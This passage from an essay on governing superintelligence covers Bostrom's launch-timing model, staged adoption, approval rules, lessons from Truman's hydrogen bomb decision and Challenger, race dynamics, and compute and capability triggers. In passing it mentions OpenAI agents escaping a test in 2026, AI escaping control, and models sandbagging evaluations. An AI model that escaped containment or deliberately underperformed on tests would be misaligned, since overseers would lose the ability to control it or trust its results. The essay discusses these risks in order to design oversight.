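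He starts with a choice between now and never. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, people would live for about another 1,400 years. If $x$ is the chance that the AI kills everybody, building it lengthens the average life when

$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

that is, when $x$ is below about 97%. Most of this comes from the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give 33%.

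Nobody has to choose between now and never, though, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make the AI safer. If the risk starts at $p_0$ and falls continuously at a rate $r$, the best time to launch is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1},$$

where $m_0$ is the yearly death rate before the AI and $m_1$ the rate after it. Long waits make sense only if the risk is very high and progress on safety is neither very fast nor very slow. If it is fast, the work is soon done, and if it is slow, waiting achieves little. Otherwise the best delay is usually a few years at most. Bostrom tries several complications. Caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the wait, a better quality of life after AI shortens it, and aversion to gambling with one's life lengthens it somewhat. None of these changes the overall picture much.

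He sets $m_0$ at 2.5% a year because people have 40 years left on average, an assumption that matters a great deal for short waits. Only about 0.75% of the world's people now die each year, since most are fairly young. A rate of 2.5% may be a fair average over several decades, but it more than triples the deaths expected during a wait of a few years. With a risk of 10% that falls by a fifth each year, his formula gives a wait of about five weeks if $m_0$ is 2.5% and more than five years if it is 0.75%.

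Bostrom advises developing a system capable of AGI quickly, then pausing for months or a small number of years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have such a system, because they can study it directly and use it to help them. Progress would be very rapid for weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year, followed by diminishing returns. The pause should be short if the system keeps passing safety tests and longer if it keeps failing them.

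This only works if the developer can keep the system under control during the pause. In Bostrom's model the catastrophe can happen only at launch, but the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 escaped from a test. If the system is most dangerous when it first exists, building it quickly shortens the time when preparation would have helped most.

Critics most often object that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, so his calculation gives no weight to the later generations that extinction would prevent. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom writes that he wouldn't argue that this is the correct way to count. The paper also states that it doesn't advocate any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads it as a case for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present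 circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, is one of the existing people whose lives Bostrom wants to lengthen, but he fears that the race to superintelligence could kill him before he is 65.

The comparison with surgery is also weaker than it looks because a patient decides for himself, while a federation would decide for everyone. Bostrom points out that old and sick people have more reason to want an early launch than young and healthy ones. He would accept a much longer delay if ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing, but he doesn't estimate how likely this is.

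### An example of when to stop waiting

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system carries a 10% risk of killing everyone if its developer launches it now, and that each year of preparation lowers the risk by a fifth. If the launch goes well, nobody dies of disease or old age any more. During each year of waiting, about 0.75% of living people die, and the AI might have saved them.

| Years already waited | Risk if the launch is now | Fall in risk over the next year | People who die over the next year |
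|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.0 points | 0.75% |
| 1 | 8.0% | 1.6 points | 0.75% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 1.3 points | 0.75% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 1.0 points | 0.75% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 0.82 points | 0.75% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 0.66 points | 0.75% |

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk will fall over the next year by more than the share of people who will die in that year. This stops being true after about four and a half years, when the risk is just under 4%. By then, around 280 million people who might have lived will have died, but the expected number of deaths from the AI will have fallen by more than 500 million. The result is the same if the cures arrive ten years after the launch, because each year of waiting still postpones them by a year.

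The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let $d$ be the share of people who die each year, $s$ the share of those deaths that the AI would prevent, and $f$ the proportion by which the risk falls each year. Let $k$ measure how bad extinction is compared with the deaths of everyone now alive, so that $k = 1$ if future generations don't count. The federation should stop waiting when the risk has fallen to

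$$p^* = \frac{s\,d}{k\,f}.$$

| What changes | How long to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.4 years | 3.75% |
| Extinction is 10 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive | 15 years | 0.4% |
| Extinction is 100 times as bad | 25 years | 0.04% |
| The AI would prevent only half of the deaths | 7.5 years | 1.9% |
| The AI would prevent none of them | As long as the risk keeps falling | As low as it will go |
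| The risk falls by half each year | 2.7 years | 1.5% |
| The risk falls by a tenth each year | 2.7 years | 7.5% |
| The risk falls by a twentieth each year, or less | No wait | 10% |

Each tenfold increase in the weight given to future generations lengthens the wait by about ten years. The long waits make sense only if the risk keeps falling by a fifth every year for decades, which is doubtful. Waiting can also harm future generations if something else might destroy humanity in the meantime and a safe AI would prevent it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of deploying AI against the danger of waiting and finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In the example here, if other disasters carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk from AI falls to 0.5%, after about 13 years,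 however much weight future generations have.

If preparation doesn't lower the risk, waiting only means more people die, and the choice is between launching now and never launching. Somebody who counts only living people and believes in the cures would launch at a 10% risk, while somebody who thinks extinction is 100 times as bad would never launch.

The last rows of the table contain a trap for a regulator. A developer that makes almost no progress on safety gets permission at once, at a risk of 10%, while one that halves the risk every year has to wait. An authority that used this rule by itself would reward developers for neglecting safety. It therefore needs a ceiling as well, which no developer can get past by being slow. (Rivals outside the federation who don't wait also change the sum, because the federation's delay then prevents fewer disasters.)

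### When the harm is permanent

In this example, the main loss from waiting is the lives the technology would have saved. If those lives are left out, the economic case for speed is much weaker. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that makes the economy grow faster but may cause a disaster. Sectors such as schools and banks can adopt it at different times. If the disaster happens, a sector that has already adopted the technology may be unable to stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that there won't be one.

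In their example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology can't give it up. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is dangerous after $t$ years without a disaster is

$$\mu(t) = \frac{0.2\,e^{-t/20}}{0.2\,e^{-t/20} + 0.8},$$

which is 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best plan is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and let the others follow as confidence grows. If the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it raises growth to 3.8%, it takes almost 60.

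A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly in sectors where the damage would exceed the benefits, because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. In the most exposed sector, being stuck with the technology from the start would cost about 340 times the sector's yearly output in the slower-growth case and about 2,050 times in the faster one. A few years' delay costs little by comparison. Sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits should adopt a faster-growing technology sooner.

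Unregulated companies would adopt very capable AI too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. High-risk sectors may also adopt it before low-risk ones. For example, disinformation made with AI could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. A uniform tax would slow adoption without changing the order in which sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors may use the technology freely and the others have to wait until a set date.

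This suits a federation deciding where people may use an existing AI system. It is less helpful for deciding whether to train the first superintelligence, because an AI that escapes doesn't stay in the sector that adopted it. The model also requires growth below the 4% discount rate, so it can't cover the 10% growth that Jones considers. It assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might instead teach people more, or create more risk. Years of good behaviour by weak AI systems may reveal little about how strong ones will behave.

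The economist Joshua Gans argues that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. This is a good reason not to delay uses whose worst results a court could put right, but it doesn't apply to uses that could cause extinction.

### Writing the rule down first

A government that wants to approve a project can loosen the risk limit without changing the number in the law, by changing how the risk is calculated. In the latest AI Impacts survey, for example, switching from the mean estimate to the median would cut the estimated risk almost in half. The authority should settle choices like this before it receives the first application.

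| What the authority should write down | How somebody could otherwise move the bar |
|---|---|
| Which harms count, and over how many years | Count only extinction, or only the next five years |
| How to combine the experts' estimates | Choose the mean or the median after seeing both |
| Whether the ceiling covers one run or all of them | Split a project into several applications |
| Which benefits count, and what evidence they need | Add a cure for cancer on the last day |
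| How much future generations and people in other countries count | Give them less weight when an attractive project comes along |
| How to measure progress on safety | Count money spent instead of dangers removed |
| What counts as scientific consensus and public support | Pick the most convenient survey |

Money the developer has already spent should never count as a benefit. Changing the rule should take more votes than granting permission, and a change shouldn't apply to applications the authority has already received. Otherwise the members could pass a new rule for each project they liked.

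The bar for approval can also rise. Bostrom warns that people may keep postponing a launch, each time for reasons that seem good at the time, especially when an international body has broad discretion over timing. The authority should therefore have to name the condition that a rejected applicant failed to meet and review the case on a fixed date. The applicant would still have to prove its case at the review, and would not gain permission just because the date had passed.

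The members should also work out what their ceiling implies. In the example above, a ceiling of 0.5% would lengthen the wait from about four and a half years to more than 13. Almost 7% of the people now alive would die in those nine extra years, while the risk from the AI would fall by only about three percentage points. This makes sense only if the members think extinction is several times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, or if they doubt that the AI would save those people. Either view may well be right, but the members should say which one they hold, because a new medical result could change their minds about whether the AI would save people but not about the value of future generations.

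## Why higher authorities go ahead against expert warnings

A rule written in advance restrains officials only if they still want to follow it when an attractive project comes along. Governments have sometimes approved dangerous work after their own scientific advisers told them not to. President Harry Truman did so in January 1950, when he decided to develop the hydrogen bomb.

### The advice

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. Some American physicists and officials wanted to respond with a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". It would use an atomic bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, but nobody yet knew how to make this work. The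 main supporters of the Super were the physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, Senator Brien McMahon, and Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme.

At Strauss's request, the commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years. The committee saw no limit to the weapon's power, because deuterium was cheap and designers could always add more, but it thought that only a test explosion could show whether a design worked. None of the eight members present supported a high-priority programme, and all hoped the weapon could be avoided. They were not pacifists, since they also called for more tactical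 atomic weapons and for studies of how to produce more bomb material.

The members disagreed about how firmly to refuse. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, signed an annex saying that a super bomb "should never be produced". They feared it might become a weapon of genocide. They also argued that American work on it wouldn't deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to build one. They thought instruments could very probably detect another country's work once it reached testing, so the pledge could work without inspectors.

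### Truman's seven minutes

In November 1949 David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Truman that the commissioners were split over the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*). Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against building it at that time. Smyth added that Truman could reverse a refusal more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Lewis Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted first to approach Moscow in secret about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to build the bomb if that failed or looked hopeless. All five accepted that the Soviet Union could probably develop a hydrogen bomb in about the same time as the United States.

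Truman passed the question to a committee of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to two later presidents, described what happened next in The New York Review of Books in 1982. The committee met only twice, because Lilienthal and Johnson could hardly work together. Meanwhile McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word brief, and Johnson sent him a paper by the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The chiefs wrote that it would be "intolerable" if only the Soviet Union had the weapon, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. By 19 January, before the committee had reported, Truman was telling Acheson that their argument made good sense.

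The committee brought Truman a two-page recommendation to go ahead on 31 January. When Lilienthal began to express his regrets, Truman interrupted and asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everybody nodded, and Truman said that in that case they had no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman had complained of being "blitzed" by the military, but History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* judges that he had little real doubt about the outcome.

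Truman formally ordered less than the newspapers reported. His letter to Lilienthal told the commission to find out whether the hydrogen bomb was technically feasible, according to the summary in Nonproarchive's *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). In public he spoke only of continuing work on "all forms of atomic weapons" until there was a satisfactory plan for international control, according to Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). But his advisers had already explained that only a test could settle whether the bomb was feasible. In early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort. The United States exploded a 10-megaton device on 1 November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested an intermediate type in August 1953 and a true superbomb in November 1955.

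### The option that nobody studied

Bundy thinks Truman was right on the evidence he had, but that his advisers gave him too narrow a choice. The United States could have offered the Soviet Union a ban on large thermonuclear tests. Both countries could have continued their theoretical work, but neither could have been sure of having a weapon without a test that the other would detect. The plan didn't need foreign inspectors, which the Soviet Union had angrily rejected. It was close to what Fermi and Rabi had proposed, but nobody asked them to develop the idea and no official studied it.

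Truman did have the basic ideas for a treaty. Lilienthal's memorandum mentioned that two of the advisers wanted to make refusal conditional on a Soviet pledge. It also listed among its technical premises the belief that the United States would detect the first Soviet test. But the two statements were some way apart in the memorandum, and few presidents would have combined them into a treaty themselves.

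There are good reasons to doubt that Stalin would have agreed. Bundy found no sign that Soviet leaders hesitated before starting their own programme. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, thought those leaders would have seen American restraint as either a trick or stupidity and taken advantage of it, according to a passage that EncycloSearch quotes. This is a strong objection to the majority's unconditional refusal but a weaker one to a test ban, which would have left the United States free to resume work if it detected a Soviet test.

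The weapons physicist Herbert York later examined how much the United States would have risked by waiting. Bundy finds persuasive York's technical argument that even if the Americans had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, they would have had time to develop an equivalent weapon, and their much larger stock of atomic bombs would have protected them in the meantime. In York's worst case, both countries test a true superbomb within a few months of each other in late 1955 or early 1956. So an attempt at a ban would have carried little military risk, though it probably had only a small chance of success.

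### Challenger and the use of past luck

Truman heard his advisers' warning and overrode it. In other cases, the people at the top believe the risk is much smaller than their own engineers do. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the space shuttle Challenger's solid-fuel boosters, and the shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000, equivalent to expecting only one loss in 300 years of daily launches.

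He found a similar spread in the estimates for the shuttle's main engines alone.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of an engine failure per flight |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The Marshall engineers reported to managers who thought the risk was more than 300 times lower. Seniority doesn't fully explain the gap, since the manufacturer's engineers were optimistic too. Feynman suggested that the managers may have wanted to reassure the government that paid for the programme, or may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

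The range safety officer had estimated the risk from the boosters using the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

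NASA officials also treated earlier shuttle flights as proof of safety. On some of those flights, hot gas had burned into the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, once through a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to claiming the same safety factor for a bridge after an ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through. The engineers had not designed the rings to burn at all, so the damage showed that they didn't understand the joint.

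A run of successes is also much weaker evidence than it feels. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, the chance of 24 successes in a row was almost 100%. If it was 1 in 100, the chance was still

$$0.99^{24} \approx 79\%.$$

Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should therefore have become only about 56% confident in the managers' figure. The accident on the 25th flight then shifted the odds by a factor of 1,000 towards the other figure. Likewise, an AI agent with a 1% chance of escaping from each test has a 37% chance of completing 100 tests without escaping.

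NASA also loosened its rules. To certify an engine for a given running time, two sample engines originally had to run for twice that time without failing. When cracks appeared in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, officials set the limit at 1,375 seconds, which removed the margin. They then decided to count only a broken blade as a failure, which meant that no engine had ever failed under the new definition.

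### What officials gain by going ahead

A leader who approves a successful project gets the credit, while the harm from a failed one falls on everyone. Refusal can also be politically dangerous. Bundy argues that any president who had stayed out of the hydrogen bomb race would have suffered the heaviest political damage if the Soviet Union had then seemed to break through. McMahon hinted that Congress might react badly if Truman refused. The blame for a long arms race would be spread over two countries and many governments, and if a project killed everyone, nobody would be left to assign blame.

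Leaders also leave office before many of the consequences arrive, so they have less incentive to avoid long-term risks. Suppose an AI system brings immediate benefits and carries a 1% risk of catastrophe in each of the next 20 years. The total risk is about 18%, but the risk during a leader's four-year term is only about 4%. Truman's case is poor evidence that this affects decisions, though. He left office less than three months after the first hydrogen bomb test, and when somebody suggested postponing it until after the 1952 election, he objected that this would let politics affect national security.

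Money and effort already spent make a programme harder to stop, even though nobody can get them back. A paper quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68* raised the question of whether a programme to establish feasibility would prejudge the larger decisions that followed. Acheson's draft for the committee of three had included a paragraph leaving the decision on development for later, but he removed it as a concession to Johnson. In early 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had organised American wartime science, urged Acheson to try to block the weapon before the first test. Acheson thought it was too late to change a plan with so much technical success and political support behind it. A federation that permits a "study" of very capable AI could find it similarly hard to stop.

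Secrecy gave the hydrogen bomb's supporters an advantage. Truman wanted to decide before a public debate began, and hurried once journalists started writing about the subject in January. George Kennan, the State Department's senior adviser on the question, did not know how many atomic bombs his own country had. Oppenheimer's committee obeyed an order to keep its advice secret, while supporters lobbied the White House and the Pentagon. The government had good reason to hide how a hydrogen bomb might work, but it could have told the public that it was considering one. Oppenheimer's committee had recommended releasing enough information for a public statement.

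Sponsors also like to choose who advises them. Truman's naval aide suggested that Kennan, Oppenheimer and James Conant, another signatory of the majority annex, work with the committee of three. Less independent staff did the work instead, and mostly kept to their own agencies' agendas. Bundy suspects, without direct proof, that somebody wanted a process that was easier to control.

Advisers can also learn that dissent can harm their careers. In 1954 the government held hearings on whether Oppenheimer was a security risk, and its lawyer questioned him about the annex he had signed. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reproduces the exchange. The government withdrew his clearance. Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearings, wrote that advisers in this field should be genuinely convinced that the country needed the strongest possible offensive weapons. An authority that applied such a test to AI advisers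 would hear only from people who already wanted to build.

### The belief that someone else will build it

The threat of a rival building the same technology is the hardest incentive to dismiss. When Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, the answer was yes. Suppose a project carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a rival has an 80% chance of building something similar, with the same risk, if the first government refuses. The risk after a refusal is then $0.8 \times 10\% = 8\%$. Refusing lowers the risk by only two percentage points and gives up the advantage of being first.

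This assumes that the second project would add no danger to the first. If the rival has an 80% chance of building whatever the first government does, and the two projects can fail independently, going ahead brings the total risk to

$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.92 = 17.2\%.$$

Refusing would then more than halve the risk. A government that makes the first calculation should therefore have to explain why two projects are no more dangerous than one.

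Even if they aren't, the 80% depends partly on what each side believes about the other. Let $p$ be the risk of catastrophe and $q$ the chance that the rival builds. Let $D$ be how bad it is to come second, as a fraction of how bad a catastrophe is. Building costs $p$ on this scale, while refusing costs $q\,(p + (1-p)D)$. A government that wants the lower cost will build if

$$D > \frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}.$$

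| Chance that the rival builds | Risk of catastrophe after refusing | How bad coming second must be to justify building |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 44% as bad as a catastrophe |
| 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 80% | 8% | 2.8% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 0.6% |

Suppose two governments both think that coming second is a tenth as bad as a catastrophe. Each will build if it thinks the other is more than about 53% likely to build. If both start with an estimate of 80%, both build, and each sees the other's programme as proof that it was right. If both start at 20%, neither builds, and their expectations are again correct. So a government can help start a race by announcing that one is inevitable.

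Fears that a rival is building a weapon have sometimes been right and sometimes wrong. Britain and the United States began their atomic bomb projects out of fear of a German bomb, but Holloway notes that Germany decided in 1942 not to make a serious effort to build one. The fear of a Soviet hydrogen bomb was justified, but York thought the American test of 1952 sped up the Soviet programme by proving that a much larger bomb was possible.

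### What happens when people play the race

Similar fears appear in Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about the development of AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and developers, such as Microsoft and Baidu. They compete for researchers, data and computing power, and all try to build "radically transformative" AI. An elicitation expert then questioned the three senior facilitators about what they had seen.

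The companies in the game usually stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority in their own work. Governments reacted slowly, and elections disrupted American strategy. Players stole secrets or model weights in nearly every game. Companies generally sided with their home governments, and a losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Cooperation usually required governments to intervene, and even then deception was common. But games that ended well almost always involved coordination between competitors.

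The facilitators also came to think that the best outcomes often require an agreement that guarantees each state's autonomy, whichever side gets the AI first. The formula above gives one reason this might work. If a credible guarantee made coming second only a fiftieth as bad as a catastrophe, a government that thought its rival had an 80% chance of building the AI would prefer to refuse.

These games help identify ways an agreement might fail, but they can't establish how likely a race is, because the designers put the players in one from the start. The game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it may emphasize them. The findings are also the recollections of three people who had spent years running the game and who helped write the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that even American players had trouble switching between playing a president of one party and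 a president of the other. Players also don't suffer the real consequences of losing a war, so they may be more tempted to attack than a real president would be.

### Warnings from the builders in 2026

In September 2026 some of the people building AI asked for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic before his equity vested, warned that AI could kill all humans.

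President Trump rejected new guardrails, as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). Later that month he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The United States also stayed out of the Finnish and Norwegian call and opposed the UN hosting talks. It did agree with China to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

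On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) explains that it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. These measures might catch a careless company, but they don't require anyone to slow down.

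Trump's public statements don't establish which incentive mattered most to him. He also had some reason to discount the warnings. The executives were still competing with each other, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). But a company can sincerely ask for a common limit while it keeps building. It may think, for the same reason Truman did, that stopping alone would achieve little.

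### When the authority may be right

Experts have raised alarms that came to nothing, such as the fear that particle colliders would destroy the Earth. In 1950, some of the least accurate predictions came from supporters of the hydrogen bomb. Strauss believed that Truman had acted just in time to save the country from Soviet domination, a belief Bundy calls almost certainly nonsense. Oppenheimer's majority had doubted that the Soviet Union would have a hydrogen bomb within ten years, but it took six. Oppenheimer changed his mind after 1951, when Teller's work showed that the bomb was possible. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* attributes this largely to his belief that the Soviet Union would build one anyway.

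No country has used a hydrogen bomb in war, and some leaders thought the weapon made war less likely. Holloway quotes Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, who concluded from a summit in 1955 that every country there had learned, because of the bomb's deterrent power, that none of the others wanted war. He may be right, but decades without a nuclear war are also the kind of run of successes that misled NASA. We can't tell from them how close the world came to nuclear war, or how likely one is next year.

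Safety advisers have their own bias, toward refusal, because people blame them for accidents but seldom for benefits that never arrived. A reviewer who approves a dangerous AI system may lose his career, but if he blocks a useful one, he will probably never hear from the patients it would have cured. This bias mattered little in 1949, when the General Advisory Committee knew of no non-military use for the Super. But very capable AI could save many lives, so an authority has to consider the harm of refusing it.

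Some of the 1949 advice was also outside the advisers' expertise. They knew more than Truman about whether the bomb would work, but not necessarily about what Stalin would do. Acheson asked Oppenheimer and Conant why the Soviet Union would hold back if the United States did, and they had no solid answer. Smyth admitted his "lack of special competence" on such questions. Likewise, a council on AI could accept its engineers' estimate that a system might escape but reject their view of how a rival government would respond.

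Authorities do sometimes listen. In the 1970s biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, and officials then wrote rules for the experiments instead of overruling the biologists. Truman never seriously considered using the atomic bomb in Korea. America's allies strongly opposed its use, but military studies had also found few good targets there. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere without requiring inspectors. Fermi and Rabi's idea for banning the Super would not have required them either. By 1963, though, both countries had hydrogen bombs and could continue testing underground. In the last two cases the American government gave up relatively little by listening, and the treaty also bound its rival.

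### Signs to look for

Outsiders can check for several of these problems before the authority votes if it publishes its papers. One problem alone doesn't make a decision wrong. Bundy found several in the hydrogen bomb decision and still thought Truman chose correctly between the options he had.

| Warning sign | How to check |
|---|---|
| The estimated risk falls as it moves up the organisation | Compare the testers' own figure with the one in the paper that members vote on |
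| Past success takes the place of an explanation | Work out how likely the same record would be if the risk were 100 times higher |
| The definition of failure changes | Compare the current test criteria with those in force before the first bad result |
| Members have only two options | Look for a written study of a third, such as a halt that also binds the rival |
| Permission for a "study" leads straight to building | Check whether the permission requires a separate vote before the next step |
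| A rival's plans settle the argument | Ask for dated evidence, and whether anybody has approached the rival |
| Publicity sets the deadline | Compare the date of the vote with the date by which reviewers said they could finish |
| Dissent ends careers | Follow what happens to reviewers in the years after they advise refusal |

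## Granting permission in stages

In 1950, Truman's permission to study the hydrogen bomb took about six weeks to become an all-out effort to build one. A licence that covers only one stage of the work makes this kind of escalation harder. The process starts only when a trigger obliges the developer to apply. The developer submits a safety case, independent reviewers examine it, and the central authority lets the work go as far as the next hold point, where the developer has to apply again.

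### Triggers and how they age

Computation is the easiest trigger to apply. A developer has to reserve chips months ahead, so it knows the size of a training run before the run starts, and an inspector can check the figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, uses two such triggers. Developers would have to follow safety rules above $10^{21}$ FLOP and could not exceed $10^{24}$ FLOP. MIRI's team sets its limit at $10^{24}$ FLOP too.

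Better methods gradually make any such number too high. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as in the estimate that MIRI's team cites, what took $10^{25}$ FLOP takes

$$\frac{10^{25}}{3^4} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{23}$$

after four years, and a trigger still set at $10^{25}$ misses it by a factor of 81.

Nobody knows very well how fast better algorithms are reducing the computation needed for a given result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to classify images at a fixed standard had halved every 16 months. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in early 2025 that the reduction had reached a factor of about four a year,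 which is a halving every 6 months.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | FLOP needed after four years for what took $10^{25}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers (Hernandez and Brown) | 1.7 times | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Language models, slow end (Ho and colleagues) | 1.8 times | $9 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Language models, central estimate (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8 times | $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ |
| The rate that MIRI's team cites | 3 times | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ |
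| Amodei's guess | 4 times | $4 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Language models, fast end (Ho and colleagues) | 5.3 times | $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 100. Ho and colleagues also measured only how well models predict text, so their figures leave out most of what developers gain from later training. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the improvement appears only in large models, so small runs may have become dangerous more slowly than the table suggests.

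Miotti proposes that governments meet at least once a year to lower the limits, which works for a while. But if the limits have to fall threefold each year, the upper limit of $10^{24}$ operations would have to come down to $10^{21}$ after a little over six years. A single H100 chip running at full speed can perform $10^{21}$ operations in 12 days, so the authority would by then be licensing work that a student could do.

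A trigger based on tested ability doesn't age in this way. OpenAI favours one. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory national rules based on capability, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set level. OpenAI would measure the level mainly by perplexity, along with other tests. If a model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at position $i$ in a text of $N$ tokens, its perplexity is

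$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, and worse predictors score higher. The score also depends on how a laboratory cuts text into tokens, so two models that predict a passage equally well can score differently. If the logarithms sum to −1,000 for both models, but one laboratory cuts the passage into 400 tokens and the other into 500, the first model scores 12.2 and the second 7.4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, InfoCom reports. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code.

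Even a perfect test can be run only once a model exists, and by the time the result arrives, someone may have stolen the model or it may have escaped. The model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which is called sandbagging.

The authority could also name kinds of research that always need a licence, such as using AI to automate AI research. This catches a dangerous idea before anyone uses much computation on it, and it is the only one of these triggers that could catch a breakthrough that needs little computation. But it relies on researchers to describe their own work, and American biologists' experience with such a rule is discouraging.

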